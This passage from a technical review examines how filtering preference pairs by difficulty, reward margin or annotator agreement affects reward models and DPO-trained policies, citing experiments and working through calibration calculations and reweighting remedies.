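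Lin and colleagues found signs of wrong labels in their own data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 512 training pairs, twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time on the 20% with the narrowest. When Lin and colleagues reversed their filter and trained judges on the pairs with the narrowest gaps, the judges' accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

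Purely random labels would leave accuracy at about 50%, so close calls alone do not easily explain this result. The way the gaps were measured may have contributed, because the first reward model scored the same pairs it had trained on. If a pair's label contradicts the general pattern in the data, training on that pair pushes the gap between its scores one way, training on similar pairs pushes it the other way, and the gap can end up near zero. A filter that keeps the narrowest gaps would then collect mislabelled pairs along with genuinely close ones.

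*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest reward-model project in this group, concentrated on the labels themselves. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the main, automated stage, they kept a pair if their best current reward model gave the labelled winner more than a 50% probability. Language-model judges, guided by similar human-labelled examples, decided the pairs that failed this check. A stricter route added a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. It kept a pair if this second model and either the language-model judges or the best current reward model agreed with the label.

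This is the opposite of the correctness filters in DeepSeek-GRM and R3, which drop the cases that a reference model gets right. The resulting judge built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8% over seven test sets, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. In an ablation on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting judge, while adding filtered pairs steadily raised its scores.

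Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%. If most of those pairs had been difficult but correctly labelled, reversing the labels would have taught the judge the wrong preferences, so the improvement suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

The project gives less support to removing hard pairs. A pair passes the first check at 51% confidence, so many close pairs remain. In an earlier stage, the researchers even looked for hard pairs. Whenever the judge got a human-verified pair wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool and had language models label them again. They retrieved fewer when the judge was right, and fewest when it was confident.

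Careful labelling also mattered. Labels from annotators who followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and other tools raised the judge's average score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. Some of the apparent harm from hard pairs may therefore come from labelling them quickly.

### Pairs beyond a model's reach

A correctly labelled pair can still be too hard for a small model to learn from. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue this for policies trained by DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They first measured when a model learns each pair, defined as the training step after which its implicit reward gap stays above a fixed threshold. Across 40 runs, in which four models were each trained on ten different subsets of the data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, which suggests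 that difficulty depends partly on the pair itself.

Tracking every training step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues selected data with a measure that takes less. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on one half and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this in both directions for three random splits and averaged the losses. Ranking the pairs by average loss gave a correlation of about 0.93 with the order of learning. Selecting data this way works like a graded correctness filter, except that it removes the pairs that the reference models get wrong.

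In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of a smaller Argilla dataset of about 7,000 pairs, produced better policies than training on everything. The order of the easy pairs made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the gain came from longer answers, but most of it remained after a correction for length.

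Gao and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations, using Mistral 7B and the Argilla data:

- To test for wrong labels, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs.
- To test whether the hard pairs were simply a different kind of data, they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so that the model never moved abruptly from one kind to the other. This did not help either.
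- Raising or lowering the learning rate did not prevent the decline.

The first test can rule out that most of the labels in that group were wrong, but a large minority of errors could still have caused the damage. If 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. A more selective test supports Gao and colleagues better. They reversed only the labels that ArmoRM, a separate reward model, identified as wrong, and the win rates rose by just 0.6 and 0.4 points. This suggests that wrong labels caused little of the damage, provided that ArmoRM can recognise them.

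The paper's examples suggest a mixture of causes. Around the 60% mark in difficulty, where performance starts to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks require skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the end of the ranking, some labels look wrong. One prompt is a request to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does this, while the preferred answer adds an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. Removing the last few percent of the data would mostly clean up the labels, but removing the last 40% also removes arithmetic and translation tasks.

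Losing such tasks lowered scores on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The Mistral policy trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback scored 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% instead brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, but the policies built on the other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than their ordinary DPO counterparts.

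Results across model sizes support the idea that some pairs are too hard for a given model to learn from. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the Argilla data, adding pairs from easy to hard. The best stopping point was about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Wibisono and colleagues likewise found that small base models benefited most from easy pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* treats a pair's value as specific to the model, since a pair that helps one model may harm another. If judges follow the same pattern, a developer with a large base model has less reason to drop hard pairs, and a filter tuned on a small model would discard too many pairs for a large one.

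Size is only part of the explanation, however. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied policies that learn from their own answers. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. They called a prompt difficult if its answers had a low average score. They trained on the hardest quarter of prompts and, separately, on the same number drawn at random from the rest.

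A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had previously received only supervised training reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 18.8% after training on the hard prompts and 32.1% after training on the easier ones. For Meta's more fully trained version of the same model, the figures were 38.3% and 38.7%. Both versions have 8 billion parameters, so a model's earlier training can matter as much as its size. For the weaker version, Xiao and colleagues tried replacing the preferred answers to hard prompts with the best of 20 attempts or with answers from a much larger model, but neither appreciably improved the length-corrected win rate. Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised it from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing 30% at random lowered it to 33.5%.

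These results concern difficult prompts, but a difficult prompt can still produce a pair with an obvious winner. The difficulty that Gao and colleagues measured also differs from how close the two responses are in quality. Reward gaps from ArmoRM and GPT-4 overlapped heavily across their easy, medium and difficult groups. A margin filter would therefore select quite different pairs, and neither study shows how such a filter would affect a judge.

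### Harm specific to DPO

Pang and colleagues tested the effect of margins, again on policies. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference between the two answers' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The policy's win rate rose with the margin. Training on easy pairs also converged faster and produced larger implicit reward gaps.

One proposed reason is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both the preferred and rejected answers less likely but lowers the rejected one further. When the two answers are nearly identical, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too, and the policy may move towards a third answer that nobody preferred.

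This cannot happen in the same way to a separate reward model, because it scores answers and assigns no probability to writing them. Lowering both scores equally has no effect. Some of the harm that close pairs do to policies may therefore not occur when the same pairs train a judge.

Pang and colleagues also argue that close pairs are worth keeping when training a policy, because both answers may be good and the preferred one can still serve as an example to imitate. They trained on the clearer pairs with DPO, then used ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differed least. This gave a higher length-corrected win rate than discarding those pairs or continuing with DPO.

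The benefit depended on the threshold. Treating pairs with a rating difference below 0.5 as difficult gave a raw win rate of 36.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO. Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduced the win rate to 2.6%. On Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, the policy trained with the best threshold did worse than ordinary DPO.

Removing hard pairs can also hurt performance. When Pang and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' filter to a more fully trained version of Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. The same filter had improved the win rate of the less trained version. A developer who reuses a selection rule on another model could therefore lose far more than the rule was meant to gain.

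### Win rates and the judge's confidence

Most of the gains in these studies are in win rates, which measure how good a policy's answers are. Win rates are weak evidence of whether a judge's probabilities are right, because a judge can become overconfident without changing which answers it prefers. The policies trained by Gao and colleagues had more accurate implicit rewards on test pairs, with wider gaps between the rewards, but wider gaps improve calibration only if the higher confidence is justified.

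In reinforcement learning, wider reward gaps can raise a win rate even if the judge's rankings are no better. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves too far from its starting point. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, unless the training code rescales the rewards first. Lin and colleagues' wide-gap judges were about as accurate as the others but more confident, so they may have pushed their policies further in the same direction. A judge trained only on unanimous pairs could become overconfident and have the same effect. Rescaling both judges' rewards to the same average gap before training the policies would show how much of the gain came from better judgments.

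## The case for keeping the natural mix

Filters for hard pairs and filters for clear pairs both select on one measured quantity, such as annotator agreement or the reward gap. The alternative is to train on everything, or on a random sample if the budget is too small. If 70% of the pairs in a pool are easy, a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain between 1,360 and 1,440 easy pairs. The sample will also roughly match the pool in topic, answer length, the kinds of mistakes in the answers and every other common feature, whether or not anyone has measured it. A filter can distort any of these. If most factual errors in a pool occur in pairs that annotators agree on, dropping those pairs removes most of the examples that could teach a judge to penalise factual errors.

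### Four training sets for one task

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, directly tested how the mix affects reward models. They used about 65,000 human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, in which annotators chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They kept only the comparisons that more than one person had judged. On one of these, 22 annotators split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 chose the same summary.

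They built four training sets of 2,000 each from these comparisons. The first had the highest agreement and the second the lowest, and both favoured comparisons with many votes. The third, a balanced set, covered the range of agreement rates in the dataset, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons drawn at random, so the test measures accuracy on ordinary cases, at least for this dataset.

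The balanced set produced the most accurate judge, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate by a clear margin. Gooding and Mansoor plot the accuracies without giving exact values, and they do not report calibration. They also note that few comparisons had repeated votes, so the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the balanced one. Agreement is therefore unlikely to explain why the balanced set produced a more accurate judge than the random set.

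The experiment supports a mix over either extreme, but it does not isolate the effect of removing easy cases. A filter that drops unanimous pairs keeps everything from near-unanimity to an even split, whereas the low-agreement set contained the most evenly split pairs available. When annotators split 11 to 11, there is no majority to record, so the label is effectively random. Noisy labels could therefore explain the poor result just as well as the lack of easy cases. A random draw from all pairs with at least one dissenting vote would have tested the filter more directly. The study also covers only one task, with small training sets and a base model from the 2019 T5 family.

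The natural mix also depends on where the answers came from. In the same dataset, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a basic model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from one model trained with reinforcement learning. A judge that ranks several drafts from one model may therefore get a smaller share of easy cases than its training pool contains.

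### Which qualities each judge rewards

Gooding and Mansoor also checked what their judges had learned to reward. They used *SummEval* (2020), a collection of news summaries that experts rated on four qualities: coherence (good organisation), consistency (facts that match the article), fluency (well-written individual sentences) and relevance (selection of the important content).

The measure is the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of item pairs that the judge and the experts order the same way minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The last row gives the result for ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with reference summaries.

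| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The judge trained on the random set has the highest average correlation with expert ratings across the four qualities, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the balanced and the high-agreement sets. The judge trained on the balanced set is the most accurate and agrees best with the experts on coherence and relevance, but its correlation on factual consistency is only 0.35, lower than the 0.43 that *SummEval* reports for summary length alone. The high-agreement judge has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The mix therefore seems to affect which qualities a judge rewards as well as how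 often it is right, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

One possible explanation is that people agree more readily about some qualities than others. The experts in *SummEval* disagreed most about coherence and relevance. If the Reddit annotators were similar, unanimous pairs would include many with factual errors and broken sentences, and fewer in which the better summary won for its organisation or choice of content. Gooding and Mansoor did not test this.

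The sizes of these differences are uncertain. The coefficients are based on rankings of just 17 summarisation systems, which give 136 pairs. On consistency, the high-agreement judge puts 119 of those pairs in the same order as the experts, and the balanced judge puts 92. Two unrelated rankings of 17 systems would have a correlation above 0.18 or below -0.18 about a third of the time, so the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. The judges trained on the random and balanced sets also differ by 0.34 on consistency, even though the two sets had similar spreads of agreement. Whatever caused that gap may also have caused part of the gap between the balanced and high-agreement judges.

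The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. Judges trained on either mixed set beat the one trained on the high-agreement set on coherence and relevance but trail it on consistency, and the same was true earlier in training. Selecting data by reward gap can also shift a judge's strengths. When Qi and colleagues selected the tenth of the Skywork dataset with the smallest gaps, the judge trained on it scored 13.6 points higher on RewardBench's Chat Hard section than one trained on a random tenth, but 2.0 points lower on reasoning.

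Gooding and Mansoor then used each judge to train a small summarisation model by reinforcement learning. The model trained with the balanced judge had the highest ROUGE scores, and the one trained with the low-agreement judge had the lowest. Training with the high-agreement judge did not improve two of the three scores, although that judge had been accurate on the test comparisons. However, ROUGE is a weak measure of quality. ROUGE-L, one of the three versions, correlates at only 0.07 with the experts' ratings of coherence.

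One proposal is to generate and label the easy comparisons automatically and leave the subtle ones to annotators. This would partly answer the objection that easy cases use up the labeling budget, because developers could keep them in the training set without paying people to label them.

### Partial repeats on other reward models

Later work has repeated only parts of this experiment. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and sorted the pairs of answers by their average reward gap across the ten models. They then trained a reward model from scratch on each tenth of the sorted data.

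Judges trained on the two lowest tenths, where the first models tended to prefer the answer labelled worse, did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Judges trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate. The remaining six tenths all produced useful judges, but the tenth with the widest gaps did not produce the best one. On that tenth, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on held-out pairs rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the judge learning superficial patterns.

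This matches the earlier result at both extremes and strengthens the suspicion that noisy labels caused much of the harm at the low end. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label on 96% of the 500 held-out pairs with the widest positive gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 16% of those at the bottom. But Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by reward gap, not by annotator agreement, and compared the tenths with each other instead of with a random tenth. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the natural mix would have beaten the best single tenth.

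In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did include a random baseline. They had 30 language models answer the prompts in UltraFeedback and compared several rules for choosing which two answers to label. They had a language model label the chosen pairs, then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, where they treat differences below two points as noise.

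| Rule for choosing the two answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Two answers that both look strong (two methods) | 51.4 and 52.0 |
| Random pair | 56.8 |
| Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 58.7 |
| Pair with a wide predicted gap (two methods) | 60.2 and 62.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 39.0 |

Random pairs scored about five points above pairs of strong answers but three to six points below pairs with a wide predicted gap. This is evidence for clear pairs over the natural mix, though a wide gap was not enough by itself. The last rule always paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Most of its pairs should have had an obvious winner, yet it scored 18 points below random. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since every pair compared the same two models, while the successful wide-gap rules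 chose from all 30. The rules select answers before anyone labels them, so the experiment does not test the effect of discarding labelled pairs.

Random selection also did worse in a test on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared 256,000 examples kept by an active-learning method with the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. Training on the selected examples gave consistently better results on a test of finding errors in reasoning. But both runs continued from a judge already trained on the task, so it may have learned the easy cases beforehand.

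Results for active learning more broadly are mixed. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection for reward models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection beat random selection with only three of the five methods tested for learning rewards from preferences. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), none of four active strategies reliably beat random selection for hate speech classifiers.

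A developer can also use annotator agreement without dropping the unanimous pairs or the disputed ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement on each pair as a sign of how strong the preference is and uses that information to train a reward model. On MultiPref, this raised the RewardBench score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and matched the ordinary result with about 30% fewer pairs.

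### Random selection in online training

Choosing pairs at random takes almost no computing time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection is worth the extra computing time in online DPO, where a policy writes new answers throughout training, a judge labels pairs of them, and DPO updates the policy. The experiments trained policies rather than judges.

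The four policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, to three sizes of GPT-5. Skywork-Reward-V2 and Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, fell between these.

The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, as measured by the average negative log-probability of its sampled answers. From those prompts it then picks the pairs with the widest implicit reward gaps, which favours easy pairs under the margin definition. The first step does not necessarily favour hard judgments, because a policy asked for a poem could write many different ones, some of them obviously bad. The experiment therefore tests one particular combination of uncertain prompts and clear pairs, rather than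 the removal of easy cases alone.

Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred a policy's answers after DPO to its answers before. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy, and active selection in the other 10, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 judges, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

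Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need only slight steering, and that the current policy's answers vary enough that random pairs can provide it. They tested only one active rule and no policy above 7 billion parameters, so a different rule or a much larger model might give another result.

Active selection did help the fragile Gemma 2B when it trained on harmlessness. With Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered the policy's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The win rate was 76% with active selection and 55% with random selection. With the DeBERTa judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection.

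These averages hide occasional collapses. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the policy's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing by step 500, yet its win rate rose above 70% because the judge was rewarding empty answers.

Active selection did not consistently prevent such collapses. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost 10.4 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection and 0.7 under active selection. With the DeBERTa judge on the same data, the same model gained 1.1 points under random selection and lost 9.4 under active selection. Each average covers only three runs, and a single collapse can produce a difference this large, so chance could explain much of the apparent protection.

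## What removing unanimous pairs does to the judge's confidence

Most experiments on filtering do not measure calibration, but probability theory predicts how a filter should change a judge's confidence. The prediction depends on whether the filter uses the labels.

### Filters that use the labels

Suppose a developer drops every pair in which either answer is shorter than 50 words, regardless of how annotators voted. Filtering doesn't change how annotators split on the remaining pairs, so a judge can still learn the right probabilities for them. But it has no data on short answers and must extrapolate. This is called covariate shift. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) defines it as a situation where only the distribution of the inputs may change, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

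An agreement filter uses the votes to select examples. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), a study of how language models resolve pronouns, states that a model trained on selected examples learns $P(Y \mid X, S)$ instead of $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $S$ is selection into the training set. If selection depends on $X$ alone, the two are equal wherever data remain. If it depends on $Y$, they generally differ, and collecting more data does not help because the new examples pass through the same filter. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) also separates these cases, treating selection on the input like the unbiased case and deriving a correction for selection on the label.

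Only some margin filters use the labels. A margin filter ignores them if it uses only the size of the reward gap and the scoring model never trained on those labels. Qi and colleagues' filter uses the labels, because the sign of each gap depends on which answer won. Every correctness filter also uses them. The one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, drops a generated pair if a baseline model already gives the labelled winner a probability of 80% or more.

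### A calculation with three annotators

The figures in this section are calculated rather than measured. Suppose three annotators vote independently on every pair, and each prefers answer A with probability $p$. A filter that drops unanimous pairs keeps a fraction $3p(1-p)$ of all pairs. For 1,000 such pairs with $p = 0.9$, the expected votes are as follows.

| Vote | Pairs | Votes for A | Votes for B |
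|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for A | 729 | 2,187 | 0 |
| 2–1 for A | 243 | 486 | 243 |
| 2–1 for B | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| 3–0 for B | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the full set, 2,700 of the 3,000 votes are for A. The filter leaves 270 pairs, in which 513 of the 810 votes are for A. A judge trained on the individual votes therefore learns a probability of 63% where the truth is 90%. In general it learns

$$\frac{1+p}{3}$$

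which never exceeds 67%, because every surviving pair contains a dissenting vote.

The same counts show why easy pairs matter even though each adds little to the loss. A vote for A pulls the judge's reward gap up by $1-\hat{p}$, and a vote for B pulls it down by $\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the judge currently gives to A. When $\hat{p}$ is 90%, the 730 unanimous pairs pull the gap up by a total of 216 and the 270 split pairs pull it down by 216, so the judge stays at 90%. Without the unanimous pairs, only the downward pull remains, and the judge's confidence falls to 63%.

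Training on majority labels gives a different result. A is the majority choice in 243 of the 270 surviving pairs, so the judge learns 90%, which equals $p$. This is the correct probability that one more annotator would choose A, but it is too low for the majority of a panel of three, which chooses A in 97% of all 1,000 pairs. A judge trained on the majority labels of the full set would learn 97% and be overconfident about one more annotator. Whether the filter harms calibration therefore depends on whether the developer uses the probability to predict a panel's majority or a single annotator's choice.

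| One annotator prefers A ($p$) | Pairs kept | Learned from individual votes | Learned from majority labels | True majority rate | Learned from unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 53% | 60% | 65% | 77% |
| 80% | 48% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 63% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 66% | 99% | 99.97% | 99.9999% |

None of these changes reverses a verdict, so a test of accuracy would miss them, provided that enough pairs remain to learn from.

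The effect also depends on the number of annotators. With five, a judge trained on the individual votes of the surviving pairs would give 76% when the correct figure is 90%, and could never go above 80%. With two, only pairs with split votes would survive, so the judge would learn to give 50% for every pair.

The last column of the table shows the opposite filter, which keeps only the unanimous pairs. The judge then learns $p^3/(p^3+(1-p)^3)$, whose logit is exactly three times the logit of $p$, so every reward gap triples and the judge becomes badly overconfident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) uses a milder filter in this direction, dropping examples on which a classifier has low confidence in order to make it more confident.

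Temperature scaling is a simple remedy for the overconfidence. It divides every reward gap by one number, the temperature. A temperature of 3 would restore the right probability for every pair.

No single temperature fully corrects the judge trained on the individual votes of the surviving pairs, because its gaps are too small by a factor of 3.0 near a tie, 4.0 at 90% and 6.8 at 99%. A developer who multiplied every gap by 4.0 to correct the 90% pairs would get 63% for pairs that should be at 60% and 94% for pairs that should be at 99%. This is much better than no correction, but the judge's confidence could still never exceed about 94%. With majority labels, the required factor ranges only from 1.5 to 2, so one temperature comes close.

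An exact correction exists for the judge trained on individual votes. If the judge outputs $q$, the true share is $3q-1$. But this formula needs very precise inputs, because the judge's outputs for pairs with true shares of 95% and 99% differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

It also assumes that the judge can assign each kind of pair its own probability, which a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot quite do. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. After the filter, the vote shares for these three pairs are 63%, 63% and 66%. Scores that fit the first two would imply 75% for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three exactly.

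### Divided pairs in real reward models

The calculation also assumes that the judge can recognise which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models mostly fail to do this even without an agreement filter. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They trained one version on the majority label and the other on every annotator's label. The table gives each model's average percentage confidence in the answer it preferred. "Agreed" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly divided" means that some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

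| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 78.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Divided | 79.8 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Strongly divided | 82.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 69.4 |
| Agreed to be a tie | 66.3 | 58.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| All | 76.2 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 |

A majority label hides the split between annotators, so models trained on majority labels were, unsurprisingly, about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels, which do show the split, mainly lowered confidence everywhere. On MultiPref, confidence fell by 12 points on agreed pairs and 13 on divided ones. The groups are small, with 127 agreed and 178 divided pairs in MultiPref, so differences of a point or two mean little. The models did give lower confidence to pairs that annotators called ties, which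 suggests that they can detect similar quality better than differences in taste.

The results look much better when averaged over the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy against the individual annotators' labels. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was right 66.3% of the time with an average confidence of 76.2%, so it was about 10 points overconfident. The model trained on all the labels was right 64.8% of the time with an average confidence of 64.7%. That match favours training on every label, but the averages don't show the model's failure to separate the groups. A judge that is 67% confident on pairs with near-complete agreement and 66% confident on divided ones is too cautious about the near-complete agreement pairs if it usually picks the right answer there.

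*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a measure that would reveal such errors. Within each group of inputs, it orders the cases by the judge's score, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and score, and takes the range of that total. The result comes from the group whose range is largest relative to what chance alone would produce. If agreed and divided pairs were separate groups, underconfidence in one could not cancel overconfidence in the other.

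For many pairs, a 60% preference reflects a real difference in taste that more careful labelling would not remove, so a judge has reason to track divided votes. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of divided pairs by hand and found that differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The shares overlap because a disagreement can have several causes.

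Reward models that give each answer a mean score and a variance did better at separating divided from agreed pairs. They scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where guessing gives 0.5, and their accuracy matched that of ordinary reward models. A classifier that predicts how annotators will distribute their ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both methods learn from the contrast between agreement and disagreement, so an agreement filter would remove one of the two kinds of pairs they need.

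The filter has a different effect on a judge that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart and so gives them all the same probability. If half the pairs in a pool have a $p$ of 90% and half have 60%, that probability is 75% when the judge is trained on every vote. Dropping the unanimous pairs raises the share of dissenting votes within each kind and removes far more of the 90% pairs than the 60% pairs, so the judge's probability falls to 56%. A single temperature would bring it back to 75% for every pair, but the judge would still be unable to recognise disagreement.

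### Weights for rarely sampled pairs

Reweighting addresses the distortion during training by giving more weight to examples that had a low chance of entering the training set, so that the sample represents the whole pool again. The idea comes from survey sampling. *K-ABENA* (2026) states that it requires every example to have a known chance of selection greater than zero.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a developer who picks examples one at a time from a fixed pool, without putting any back. If the pool has $N$ examples, the developer labels $M$ of them, and the $m$-th pick had probability $q_m$, its weight is

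$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

If 100 examples are to be labelled from a pool of 1,000, an example chosen first at random has a probability of 0.001 and a weight of 1. If the selection rule made that example twice as likely to be chosen, its weight would be 0.55, and if the rule made it a tenth as likely, its weight would be 9.1. The weights approach 1 as the labelled set grows to include the whole pool. With these weights, the average loss on the selected examples is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole pool.

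A filter that drops all unanimous pairs breaks the condition. An example with no chance of selection never appears, so there is nothing to attach a weight to. Farquhar and colleagues show that the expected result is then

$$r - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in I} L_n\right]$$

where $r$ is the true average loss, $I$ is the set of excluded examples and $L_n$ is the loss on example $n$. They note that this bias is sometimes small enough to accept. But a small missing loss can still have a large effect on confidence, because in the three-annotator calculation the excluded pairs supplied all of the upward pull. Reweighting the surviving pairs cannot replace it. Votes for A make up at most two-thirds of any surviving pair, so they make up at most two-thirds of any weighted average of those pairs.

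The developer can remedy this by keeping some of the easy pairs, for example a random tenth of the unanimous ones, each given a weight of ten. Of the 1,000 pairs in the calculation, 73 unanimous and 270 split ones remain, about a third of the original set. On average, the weighted votes for A again number 2,700 out of 3,000, and the judge learns 90%. Without the weights, it would learn 71%. The weighting makes the result somewhat less stable, since a careless vote in one of the 73 pairs counts ten times.

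*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a gentler version of this remedy on other models. In each pass through the data, the method skips a random half of the examples with below-average loss and doubles the gradients of the other half. The skipped examples change from pass to pass, and the last eighth of training uses all the data. The method matched the accuracy of full training on image classification with 40% less computation, and used 20% less when fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions.

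By contrast, permanently dropping the half of an image dataset that one scoring method ranked least informative lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Dropping a random half lowered it by 6.1 points, so most of that loss came from having less data. These experiments support the claim that weighted skipping does little harm. They are weaker evidence of how much bias hard filtering causes, and they used weights of two to four, which are milder than a weight of ten.

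Unbiased weights do not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights clearly reduced test loss in linear regression, but slightly worsened test loss and accuracy for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. When they repeated the test with a different image set, another training method and balanced classes, the results were similar to or slightly worse than those without the weights.

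Part of the reason is that a straight line has to fit all the points at once, so overrepresented points pull it away from the rest, whereas a large network can fit different regions separately. Farquhar and colleagues also point to overfitting, which makes a network's loss lower on its training data than on new data. Active learning has the opposite effect, because it picks unusually hard examples, which have a higher loss than average. The two errors partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. In *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) therefore used the weights to measure how much their networks overfitted, but not to train them.

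This is weaker grounds for omitting the weights after an agreement filter. In those experiments, the selection rule chose examples before anyone had labelled them, so a flexible network could still learn the right probabilities wherever it had data. An agreement filter changes the vote shares, and a flexible judge will fit the wrong shares more closely than a simple one would. It is an open question whether overfitting would offset any of this in a judge with billions of parameters.

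### Recalibration and the choice of calibration set

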